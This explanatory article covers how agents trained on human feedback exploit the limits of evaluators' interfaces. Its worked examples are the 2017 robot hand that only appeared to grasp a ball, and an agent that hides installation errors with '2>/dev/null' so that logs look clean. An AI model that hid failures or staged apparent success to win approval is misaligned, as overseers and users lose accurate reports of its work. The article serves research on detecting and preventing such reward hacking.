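# How agents trained on human feedback exploit the limits of the feedback interface

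## How human judgements become a reward, and what the interface leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions, a formula scores the results, and training adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions (its policy) to raise the score. This works well for games, which already have scores. Nobody has a formula for a tidy room or a helpful answer, but most people can recognise both. In RLHF, people therefore judge samples of behaviour, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the predictions replace the formula's scores in training the agent.

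According to Casper, Davies and colleagues in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), RLHF had by then become the central method for finishing large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude. It remains in use, for example in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model that ends with RLHF after separate stages for reasoning and code.

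The people who judge an agent rarely see everything it did. They get a short video, a log or a pair of answers, and have seconds or minutes to decide. Training therefore rewards bad behaviour that looks good to them, and an agent that tries enough variations may well find some. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reported the best-known case, in which a simulated robot held its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

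### The training loop

The standard form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games.

1. The agent acts. Its policy is random at the start, and the software records what the agent observes and does.
2. An evaluator compares two clips from these recordings, each one to two seconds long, and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The hired contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair.
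3. The software fits a reward model, a neural network that gives a number to each moment of behaviour, so that the numbers match the evaluators' choices as closely as possible.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. The changed policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new clips for step 2.

In practice the steps run at the same time. The reward model saves human time, because an agent needs far more scores than people could give. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true score across the simulated robot tasks. With 900, it taught a hopping robot to do backflips in under an hour, though the researchers had no scoring formula for backflips.

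Step 3 needs some rule that connects scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the evaluator prefers clip A to clip B, and $R(A)$ is the sum of the reward model's scores over clip A. The probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' sums. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the software discards "can't tell" answers.

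The model assumes that every clip has a value on a single scale, and that evaluators choose according to those values with some noise, which matters less the further apart the values are. Less obviously, it also treats a choice between two videos as a choice between the events they show. In the robot tasks, the evaluator judges a video, but the scores apply to the agent's own record of observations and actions, and the formula has no term for what the evaluator saw.

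For language models, answers to the same prompt replace the clips, and training usually adds a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The formula for fitting the reward model stays the same, so the same term is still missing.

### What people want, what they approve, what the reward model predicts

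Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. $R^*$ is what people actually want, such as a correct program. $R^{human}$ is what evaluators approve; they are usually individuals working under a time limit. $R^{train}$ is the reward used during training, typically the reward model's prediction of $R^{human}$. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs may account for much of what the paper found in its experiments, but the definitions do not depend on those experiments.

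Even when human judgements are good, the reward model can copy them badly, so that $R^{train}$ differs from $R^{human}$. Christiano and colleagues deliberately produced a clear case by collecting all their comparisons at the beginning of training. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and so played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Anyone who watched a few minutes of this would presumably have marked it down, and continuing to ask people for comparisons during training fixed the problem.

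A gap between $R^*$ and $R^{human}$ arises when the evaluators themselves approve of bad behaviour. A reward model that copied them perfectly would still reward that behaviour, and collecting more comparisons would not correct the error, because they would repeat it. The agent can exploit what Casper and colleagues describe as the difference between "what is good and what is evaluated positively". They class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that better technique can reduce it but not remove it.

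Researchers tend to call both failures "reward hacking". Wang and colleagues, for example, define a single "proxy gap" for both, the true objective minus the reward used in training. That is fine for many purposes, but it obscures who could notice the problem. Wen and colleagues point out that when an output fools only the reward model, people can still reject it once they recognise it as bad. That protection is lost when the output fools people too. They also think people are harder to exploit, because the agent trains on $R^{train}$ and never observes $R^{human}$ directly. The agent can exploit people only indirectly, when evaluators fall for something, the reward model learns to score it highly, and the agent learns to produce it.

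Showing the suspicious behaviour to the same evaluators through the same interface usually reveals which failure has occurred. If they reject it, the reward model learned their judgements badly. If they approve it and change their minds only after seeing more, the interface left out information they needed.

### The feedback interface and its limits

The feedback interface is everything between the behaviour and the recorded judgement, including the display, the time allowed, when the question is asked, and the answers on offer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes affect users. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues similarly complain in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that much of the research tests new algorithms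 with synthetic feedback, in which a program looks up the true score and answers accordingly. Because the program doesn't get tired or read a screen, these tests can't reveal problems with the interface.

The 2017 experiments already contain each kind of limit. The display, for example, was video, which does not show torque. The standard scores for the robot tasks subtract points for large torques, which strain the joints, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would be less attractive for a real robot, whose motors cost money to replace.

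Time limits can hide flaws from evaluators, much as the display can. Evaluators who have ten seconds to look for a flaw that takes ten minutes to find will probably miss it, so Casper and colleagues treat limits on time and attention as partial observation in effect. They add that evaluators are often paid per item, which gives them a reason to hurry. The clip length used in 2017 was a compromise. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and the researchers looked for the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their effort working out what was going on. That length may have been too short for the game Qbert. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level, but with synthetic feedback it eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that short Qbert clips were confusing,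 but their general list of reasons why human labels did worse than synthetic ones also includes labelling errors and disagreement between contractors.

The timing of a judgement matters because consequences take time to appear. The contractors were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. These rules are sensible if the aim is consistent labels, but they also mean that a move earns approval if it looks fine in the clip and leads to disaster two seconds after the clip ends. A chatbot that asks for a thumbs-up directly below its answer has the same weakness, because the user has not yet tried the advice.

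A choice between two items records which one the evaluator preferred, but not by how much. Lambert notes that even when early work at Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale, the reward model was trained only on which side of the middle each rating fell. Casper and colleagues give an example of the problem this can cause. Suppose evaluators always value behaviour A at 1. They value behaviour B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merit and value it at 0. On average they value B at 4, four times as much as A. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks A higher and the agent learns A.

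We can attribute a verdict to a limit of the interface if the same evaluator would change it with full access to what happened and enough time to examine it. Keeping the evaluator the same excludes other problems. Two people who want different things will still disagree however much they see, and someone who enjoys flattery will still enjoy it after a careful reading. Some work is also too hard for evaluators to judge, even without a time limit. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

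Researchers who run this test usually substitute a panel of untimed experts for evaluators with full access. The experts are different people from the hurried evaluators, so some of the difference in their verdicts may come from skill. People are also less committed to their verdicts than one might expect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This is one small study of text in which the participants had no stake, but it suggests that a changed verdict proves little by itself. A fair test would have some evaluators judge twice through the same interface and others judge the second time with full access, then compare how many in each group change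 their minds.

### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more human judgements works well against random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that the evaluator answers uniformly at random in 10% of cases, however clear the difference between the clips. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the fitted probability becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95.

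A majority vote corrects most independent errors of this sort. If each evaluator is right 90% of the time, a majority of five is right about 99% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 99.97%. Reward models can also tolerate a good deal of random error. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset at random, a reward model's accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the effect depended heavily on which labels were swapped. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the easiest 30% left it largely intact.

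Suppose that a camera angle makes the worse of two behaviours look better to 60% of the people who see it. Adding evaluators then makes the majority more likely to be wrong, from about 68% of the time with five evaluators to about 98% with 101 and practically always with 1,001. When fitted to this 60:40 split, the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse behaviour a lead of about 0.41. The allowance for random answers raises the lead to about 0.45, because it treats some of the correct minority labels as careless clicks.

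The evaluators in this example never influence one another, and their errors are statistically independent but still biased in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out the algebra for a different cause, psychological strain on annotators. If a fraction $f$ of the judgements come from conditions that shift the probability of choosing an answer by $\delta$, the average shifts by $f\delta$, however many judgements are collected. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and its numbers are illustrative, but the algebra also applies to interface limits, where $f$ will often be 1 because everyone looks at the same kind of screen.

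Training can also amplify small shifts in human judgements. Raising the probability that people choose an answer from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the reward difference. At the theoretical optimum, however, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

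Researchers have mostly not measured how much of the error in real human judgements is shared between people. The errors they list do look shared, with many people leaning the same way for the same reason rather than choosing at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes feedback as biased towards whatever is easy to judge, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names a preference for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones.

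The usual quality checks are poor at catching this. Annotation projects often check whether evaluators agree, but people who are fooled by the same camera angle will agree with each other. A rising score during optimisation doesn't rule the problem out either. Wu picked the best of more and more candidate answers using a reward model trained on noise, since half of its labels had been swapped. Its scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but scores from a reward model trained on the clean labels did not improve. To expose an error that evaluators share, at least some labels have to be collected under different conditions, such as from a second camera angle or by asking the same question again once the consequences are known.

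## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball

OpenAI described the grasping case in one paragraph and one animation, in a post of 13 June 2017. The robot was supposed to grasp items, but it moved its hand between the camera and the object and kept it there. In the animation, the object is a ball, and on the evaluators' screen the hand overlapped it and seemed to be holding it. The post gives this as an example of how training in some domains can produce agents that "trick the evaluators". The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth.

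OpenAI's post doesn't say how often the false grasp occurred, how many people it fooled or how the researchers discovered it. They wrote that they had "addressed this particular problem", which suggests that the lines helped, but they gave no figures from before and after. The accompanying paper by Christiano and colleagues doesn't mention the case. Its eight robot tasks involve movements such as running, swimming and balancing. The closest to grasping is Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip towards a red dot, but the arm moves in a flat plane, so depth doesn't matter. The clip lengths and judging times given in the paper may therefore not apply to the grasping task. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the partner post from DeepMind's side of the team, uses the endless Pong volleys as its example of a failure. The false grasp is good evidence that this kind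 of failure can happen, but it doesn't show how common it is.

### Why one camera cannot show the gap

In a pinhole camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a small hole onto a sensor. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ from the hole makes an image of width

$$w = f\,\frac{W}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the distance from the hole to the sensor. Since $f$ is the same for everything in the picture, only the ratio of width to distance affects how wide something looks.

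OpenAI published no measurements, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the robot's fingers are 8 cm apart and 80 cm from the camera, and a ball 10 cm wide is directly behind them at 100 cm. Then 8/80 = 10/100, so the gap between the fingers and the ball have the same width in the image. The fingers seem to touch the ball on both sides, though they are 20 cm in front of its centre. Fingers 6 cm apart at 60 cm would look equally well placed, as would fingers 9 cm apart at 90 cm. An agent that tries out movements more or less at random therefore has many more ways to produce a false grasp than a real one.

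The picture contains some clues to the hand's depth. The hand covers part of the ball, so it must be in front, but the overlap doesn't show how far in front. Part of the hand is often in front of the ball in a real grasp too. The fingers also look 25% thicker at 80 cm than at 100 cm. An evaluator who knew exactly how thick they should look could spot this, but that is hard to know when watching a plain simulated scene.

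The two problems here are depth ambiguity, the loss of distance along the line of sight, and occlusion, when one object hides another. Even at the right distance, a hand can cover its own fingertips, so nobody can see whether they touch the ball. A camera at the side solves the depth problem by showing the missing distance as width. From a metre to the side, the 20 cm between the hand and the centre of the ball looks twice as wide as the ball. But the side camera has blind spots too.

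### How the mistake enters the reward

Suppose an evaluator compares a false grasp with a near miss, in which the hand is at the right distance but closes a few centimetres to the left of the ball. The near miss is closer to success, but it looks like a failure. If evaluators prefer the false grasp 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score ahead by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. With the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used, the gap grows to $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. The agent then trains on these scores and produces more false grasps.

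A real grasp doesn't necessarily score higher than a false one. If evaluators can't tell them apart, they choose each about half the time, and the reward model gives both the same score. The false grasp is also easier. An agent attempting a real grasp will sometimes knock the ball away, which evaluators can see, but a hand hovering 20 cm in front of the ball never touches it.

In the paper's robot tasks, the reward model scores the agent's own observations, not the video. If the grasping task worked the same way, and the observations included the positions of the hand and the ball, the data contained the 20 cm gap between them. The reward model would still learn the error, because it is fitted to people's choices and people chose the false grasp. A model that gives the false grasp a lead of 1.39 has an average prediction error (cross-entropy, the quantity that fitting minimises) of 0.50.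 A model that reverses the scores, and so ranks the clips correctly, has an error of 1.33. Fitting therefore pushes the model toward the wrong ranking. Precise positions can even make things worse, because the model can use them to learn exactly which hand positions line up with the camera, even without data on the camera's location.

Some current systems have the same structure. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to judge whether a robot has completed its task. The model receives ten frames from the main camera and the final frames from any other cameras. For about a fifth of the training episodes (10,216 of 52,598), the labels came from other AI models, starting with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which received only four frames from the main camera. Chen kept only labels on which these models confidently agreed. This removes many errors,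 but two models given the same misleading frames may well agree on the wrong answer, and RoboJev's additional views would not stop it from learning that answer.

This is a risk in the design, not something Chen observed. RoboJev was right about 93.3% of 135 videos from the robotics community in which the outcome was clear. However, a person had judged which outcomes were clear by watching the videos, and had set aside another 65 of the 200 as ambiguous. Viewpoint may not always be the reason, as an instruction can also be vague. Videos that evaluators recognise as ambiguous do little harm because people can leave them out, much as the 2017 software discarded "can't tell" answers. A convincing false grasp is worse because evaluators don't realise that they can't tell what happened.

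### Depth cues and extra cameras

Depth cues such as OpenAI's white lines are the easiest improvement, since they take very little work to add in a simulator and add little to the time each judgement takes. Evenly spaced lines on a surface look closer together the further away they are, so a viewer can read off the distance of anything that touches the surface. To judge the distance of a hand in mid-air, the viewer also needs its shadow or an upright marker. The cues don't help with occlusion, and an evaluator in a hurry can ignore them. OpenAI also added its lines after discovering the false grasp, and it is harder to choose the right cue for a trick that nobody has noticed.

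A second camera removes more of the ambiguity. If a viewer can find the same point in two pictures taken from different angles, the two lines of sight cross at its actual position. Two views can still leave doubt about small gaps, points hidden from both cameras, and whether a hand touching an object has a firm hold on it. A second camera is easy to add in a simulator, but the evaluator needs time to check the extra view. In a job as large as the backflip's, with 900 comparisons, each extra second per comparison would add 15 minutes.

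Most of the recent measurements of how much a second view helps come from automated judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) used 180 recordings of real robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, split equally among success, partial success and failure. Its judge classified 83.9% correctly from one view and 92.8% from several, a difference of 16 recordings. Two older single-view judges scored below 40%, where guessing would get 33%, and the researchers blamed this mainly on occlusion. Occlusion can't be the main reason, because their own judge did far better with one view. The nine-point gain from giving that judge more views is the more believable estimate of how much the extra cameras helped.

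Extra camera views also don't help if the judge ignores them. *FailBench* (2026) describes a case similar to the one from 2017, in which a robot was supposed to pick up some black grapes. From the first camera, the grapes seem to be between the gripper's jaws, but two other cameras show them still lying on the table. The model judging the attempt received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. In the errors that the researchers inspected, the model often named what it was unsure about and then declared success anyway. They inspected only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so the pattern is worth checking for, but its frequency hasn't been measured. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) tries to prevent such mistakes with a prompt for reviewing demonstrations, which tells the model to combine close-ups from the wrist with the view from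 above and warns that a closed gripper does not prove a grasp. Human evaluators could easily be given the same advice.

The position of the second camera also matters. *MVR* (2026) trained simulated robots with a reward based partly on videos, and tested adding a camera to the robot's wrist. Average success hardly changed (51% with it and 54% without), but the camera clearly helped on tasks that depend on contact, such as unplugging a peg, and slightly hurt some that need only broad arm movements. On real robots, a wrist camera can also get too close to an object for its depth sensor to focus. In *ShapeGrasp* (2026), which used a wrist camera to work out the shapes of objects before grasping them, the sensor gave usable readings in only 50 of 90 runs.

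Showing the side view in only some comparisons would save effort, but it is better for detecting the problem than for fixing it. Suppose that evaluators who also see the side view prefer the false grasp only 10% of the time, instead of 80%. If one comparison in ten includes the side view, the false grasp still wins 73% of all comparisons, and its lead in the reward only falls from 1.39 to about 1.0. The side view has to appear in more than 43% of comparisons before the honest near miss comes out ahead. A much smaller sample is enough to show that the two groups of judgements disagree. The researchers can then change the display for everyone or discard the judgements made without the side view.

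Some researchers make up for missing cameras by having a model predict the hidden view, as *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) does for robots whose view of an object is blocked. This may well help a robot decide where to reach, but it would be a poor way to help evaluators. The predicted view would show what is usually behind a hand in that position, and a false grasp fools evaluators because it looks like the usual case, a real grasp.

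### Views that people can rotate

A fixed second camera can still miss the relevant side. If the software has stored the whole scene in three dimensions, the evaluator can rotate it and zoom in. This removes most depth ambiguity and much of the occlusion, but the inside of a closed hand may remain hidden, and the evaluator has to think to look in the right place. Inspecting the scene also takes time, especially when it moves, because people may have to replay it from several angles. Storing the scene is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot someone has to reconstruct it from cameras, and any part that no camera saw will be missing or made up.

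Rotatable displays are already common for judging computer-generated 3D objects. In *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), people could turn and zoom each object while marking nine kinds of defect, but they still disagreed a good deal. Agreement between trained annotators on whether an object had fused or incomplete parts was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two expert 3D artists using the same display reached 0.42. Automated judges, which received fixed pictures, did about as well with six views as with 14. At least for these judges and objects, better judgement seems to help more than extra pictures after the first few angles.

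Another option is to remove things that distract from shape. *Eval3D* (2025) placed an ordinary colour video of each object next to a video of its surface normals, which show the direction each part of the surface faces. A painted-on window and a real recess can look identical in colour, but only the recess changes the surface normals. Annotators who used this display to compare objects for geometric consistency agreed 86.8% of the time.

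The robot hand also has a parallel in generators of 3D objects, which developers often train with reward models that rate flat images. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *DreamCS* that such ratings can favour objects that look plausible from some angles but have structural flaws from others. The best-known flaw is the Janus problem, named after the two-faced Roman god, in which a generated animal may have one face at the front and another at the back, each of which looks fine in its own picture. To address this, they built a reward model that rates the object's 3D mesh (the network of small flat pieces that makes up its surface) and trained it on more than 30,000 meshes. A language model scored the meshes first, and people then checked the scores because the model tended to set them too high.

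The parallel is limited because, as Zou and colleagues note, the usual way of building 3D objects with a generator of flat images produces Janus faces even without human ratings, so the ratings can't be the original cause. Flat-image rewards also don't always lead to bad shapes. *Preference Score Distillation* (2026) also used a reward model for images, but applied it less directly to the object, and scored 80.97 for geometric consistency against 70.39 for an earlier method. *Nabla-R2D3* (2025) started from generators that already work in three dimensions, used only image-based rewards, some of them designed to judge geometry, and reported fewer geometric flaws than simpler ways of training on rewards. Flat ratings make bad shapes possible, but whether training produces them depends on the generator and on how strongly and directly the method optimizes for the ratings.

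### Stereo and virtual reality

Stereo displays give each eye a slightly different picture. In the earlier example, where the hand and the ball are 20 cm apart, a viewer whose eyes are 6.5 cm apart would see them shift relative to each other by about 16% of the ball's width between the two pictures, which should be easy to notice. With a gap of 2 cm, the shift is only 1.3%, or about one pixel if the ball is 100 pixels wide. A headset that follows the viewer's head can produce a larger shift, because leaning 20 cm to the side moves the hand by half the ball's width when the gap is 20 cm. Neither method helps when the hand hides the fingertips from every position the viewer can reach.

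de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, tested with people whether the display changes judgements of a robot. Their robot drove past a standing person on its way to a goal. Each of 31 participants judged the same 25 pairs of routes three times: in a virtual reality headset, in a flat video from above and in a flat video from the standing person's position. Participants felt more confident with the headset, and 81% ranked it the most useful of the three.

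Their choices in any two of the displays agreed only 67% to 69% of the time. The researchers conclude that preferences change with the display, but the study never showed anyone the same pair twice in the same display, so the display might have had no effect. If each answer matched the person's underlying preference 81% of the time in every display, agreement would also be about 69%.

The trained robots provide some further evidence. The researchers trained one policy on the judgements from each display. The robot's closest distance to the person averaged 1.33 m when it was trained on headset judgements and 1.20 m when it was trained on judgements of videos from above, compared with 1.25 m when it was trained without any preferences. This fits the finding that, where participants changed their minds, they tended to accept more direct routes, sometimes closer to the person, when watching flat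 video. Several training runs per display would make the evidence more convincing, since two runs on the same judgements can also produce different policies.

There is also no correct answer to how much room a robot should leave, so the study can measure whether people judge differently in a headset, but not whether they judge more accurately. A false grasp would be a better test, because there is a correct answer to whether the hand is holding the ball. The headset sessions were also slow. Each participant needed about an hour to make 75 comparisons and fill in the questionnaires, and had to watch both routes in full before answering.

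### Contact and force readings

Pictures show where objects are, but people have to infer whether the objects touch and how hard. A simulator already computes contacts, so it only has to display them, while a real robot needs sensors in its fingers to detect them. Contact readings would answer some questions that automated judges get wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) found that even leading models can fail to tell whether a grasp is secure, or whether an object has been put down or is still hovering. In one example, a model gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel after describing a release that the video did not clearly show.

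A single measurement can sometimes reveal a false grasp. In the pinhole camera example, the fingers are 8 cm apart and the ball is 10 cm wide, so if the ball is rigid, they can't be holding it by its sides. An evaluator could see this without a second camera if the finger opening were printed next to the video. Closing the hand is another simple test. In *World Action Agent* (2026), a robot's control model identified both fingers as being in position around a box of pudding, though the side view showed the box out of line with them. The fingers then closed on nothing, and the model detected the failure in the next picture.

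Contact and force readings alone do not prove a grasp, because a finger pressing the ball against the table produces both. Evaluators need some training to interpret these readings, and they need to see them together with the images. Without the readings, people will still judge force if asked. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, using criteria that included control of force and effort. All three chose the same video in about 80% of cases. This is good agreement on which robot did better overall, but it does not show that any of them could see how hard the robot was gripping.

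## The software agent judged from its log

Evaluators can misread a text log much as they can misread a video. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that sets up a user's computer by typing commands. It has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets other programs run calculations on the card. The computer writes the output of each command to a log, and the evaluator sees only this log.

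The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard its error messages. A successful installation still prints its confirmation, but a failed one prints nothing, so the log looks the same as if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped. Evaluators who assume that it stopped will prefer this log to one that ends in an error, so training rewards the agent for hiding its failures.

Lang and colleagues invented this case and kept it very simple. It is less realistic than the false grasp, but they could calculate exactly how suspicious evaluators have to be before hiding errors stops benefiting the agent.

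### From the log to the reward

The usual formula for human choices has no term for what the evaluator saw, so Lang and colleagues add one. Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt at the task. The true return $G(s)$ is what the attempt is worth to the evaluator, whether or not they know what happened. The observation $O(s)$ is the part they see, in this case the log. Their belief $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability they give to each possible course of events $s'$ after seeing $o$. The apparent return is then

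$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

The evaluator considers every attempt that could have produced the log and averages their values, giving more weight to the attempts that seem more likely. If the log seems equally likely to have come from an attempt worth 0 or one worth −2, the evaluator values it at −1, whichever attempt it came from.

Evaluators in this model use the Bradley-Terry rule to choose between logs based on apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}$. Training treats these choices as comparisons of true return, $G$. Given enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The agent ends up with the policy $\pi$ that has the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, when people wanted the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$. The problem also affects direct preference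 optimization, a common method that trains a language model on human choices without fitting a separate reward model.

### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

This illustration uses simpler numbers than the paper. Suppose the agent has one package to install and the installation succeeds half the time. An evaluator who sees an empty log believes with probability $p$ that it hides a failure, and otherwise assumes that the agent skipped the job.

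| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Confirmation | 5 | 5 |
| Failure with normal logging | Error message | −1 | −1 |
| Failure with errors hidden | Nothing | −2 | −2p |
| Installation skipped | Nothing | 0 | −2p |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user will only discover it later, probably in the middle of something else.

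Normal logging is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, and it appears to be worth the same because the evaluator can see what happened. Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5, but it appears to be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2p) = 2.5 − p, which is more than 2 whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.2, for example, hiding errors appears to be worth 2.3, so the agent learns to do it.

The evaluator makes the mistake in individual comparisons. With full information, they would prefer the visible failure to the hidden one about 73% of the time. At p = 0.2, however, the empty log appears to be worth −0.4, so the evaluator prefers it to the error message about 65% of the time.

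Hiding a failure looks better to the evaluator whenever p is smaller than the penalty for a visible failure divided by the penalty for a hidden one, which is 1/2 in this example. In the paper, the penalty is 5 for a visible failure and 5 + r for a hidden one, so the threshold is 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, this is 83%. An evaluator who suspects that four out of five such logs hide a failure would still train the agent to hide its errors, because a possible failure is better than a certain one unless hiding it makes it much worse.

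An evaluator with reasonable beliefs can produce the same result as a naive one. Suppose that early in training the agent splits its attempts equally among normal logging, hiding errors and skipping. Skipping always leaves an empty log and hiding does so half the time, so one empty log in three hides a failure. An evaluator who knows this will set p to 1/3, which makes hiding appear to be worth 2.17. By the end of training, the agent hides its errors every time, so every empty log conceals a failure.

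If the evaluator noticed this and raised p to 1, hiding would appear to be worth 1.5, its true value. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that evaluators who know the agent's policy and reason perfectly about it get the average value right, even if they see nothing. In practice, evaluators would have to update their beliefs as quickly as training changes the policy, and their earlier judgements would still be in the data.

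### Deceptive inflation, overjustification and the theorem

An evaluator can be wrong about an attempt in either direction. The overestimation error $E^+$ measures how much better it seems than it is, and the underestimation error $E^-$ how much worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over everything a policy might lead to. At p = 0.2, a hidden failure is worth −2 but appears to be worth −0.4, an overestimation of 1.6. Half of the attempts fail, so the average overestimation for the policy of hiding errors is 0.8, the difference between 2.3 and 1.5.

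Lang and colleagues compare each policy with $\pi^*$, the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that a policy looks better than $\pi^*$ and evaluators overestimate it more: $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$ and $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)$.
- Overjustification means that a policy is worse than $\pi^*$ but evaluators underestimate it less: $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi^*)$.

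Their main theorem is that if a policy looks better than $\pi^*$ but is actually worse, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any attempt, at least one of the two errors is zero, and so $G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s) = E^+(s) - E^-(s)$. Averaging over everything the policy might lead to gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

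The left side is larger for $\pi$ than for $\pi^*$, because $\pi$ has a higher apparent return and a lower true return. The right side must be larger too:

$$\big[\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)\big] > 0$$

Two numbers can't have a positive sum unless at least one of them is positive. If the left bracket is positive, $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation, and if the right bracket is positive, $\pi$ shows overjustification.

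This result classifies what can go wrong, but it doesn't predict how often training will go wrong or how badly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it as a requirement that the net error grow by at least as much as the true value falls. In the example, hiding errors loses 0.5 of true value but gains 0.8 from overestimation, so it looks 0.3 better than normal logging.

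Under the paper's definition, behaviour is deceptive if trial and error leads the agent to it and it gives people worse beliefs while earning the agent more approval. The agent does not have to intend to mislead anyone. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explains to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that he and his co-authors deliberately avoided claims about what goes on inside the agent.

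The comparison with $\pi^*$ also matters because almost any agent leaves people ignorant of something. Emmons gives the example of an agent that could have read you the phone book but didn't. It would be odd to call that agent deceptive just because you know fewer phone numbers than you might have. Measuring only people's errors in estimating the return, and comparing them with their errors under a policy that does the job well, avoids this conclusion.

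### The agent that logs too much

The paper's other example is an agent that shows people more than they want to see. It has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation prints something only if it fails, so a successful installation and a skipped one leave the same log. The agent can also turn on verbose output, which proves that the installation succeeded but fills the log with details that the user would rather not read.

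Suppose the installation again has a 50% chance of success, and that a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4, a visible failure −1 and skipping the installation 0. Let $q$ be the probability the evaluator assigns to success when the log is silent.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2 | 2.5q − 0.5 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |
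| Skip the installation | 0 | 5q |

If q is below 0.3, verbose logging looks best. This is overjustification, since the agent gives up 0.5 of true value so that the evaluator will not underestimate its work. If q is above 0.3, skipping looks best, because the evaluator gives the agent credit for an installation it never attempted. Default logging is the best policy, but the agent will not learn it at any value of q, because skipping leaves the same silent log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible failure. The same is true with Lang and colleagues' own numbers.

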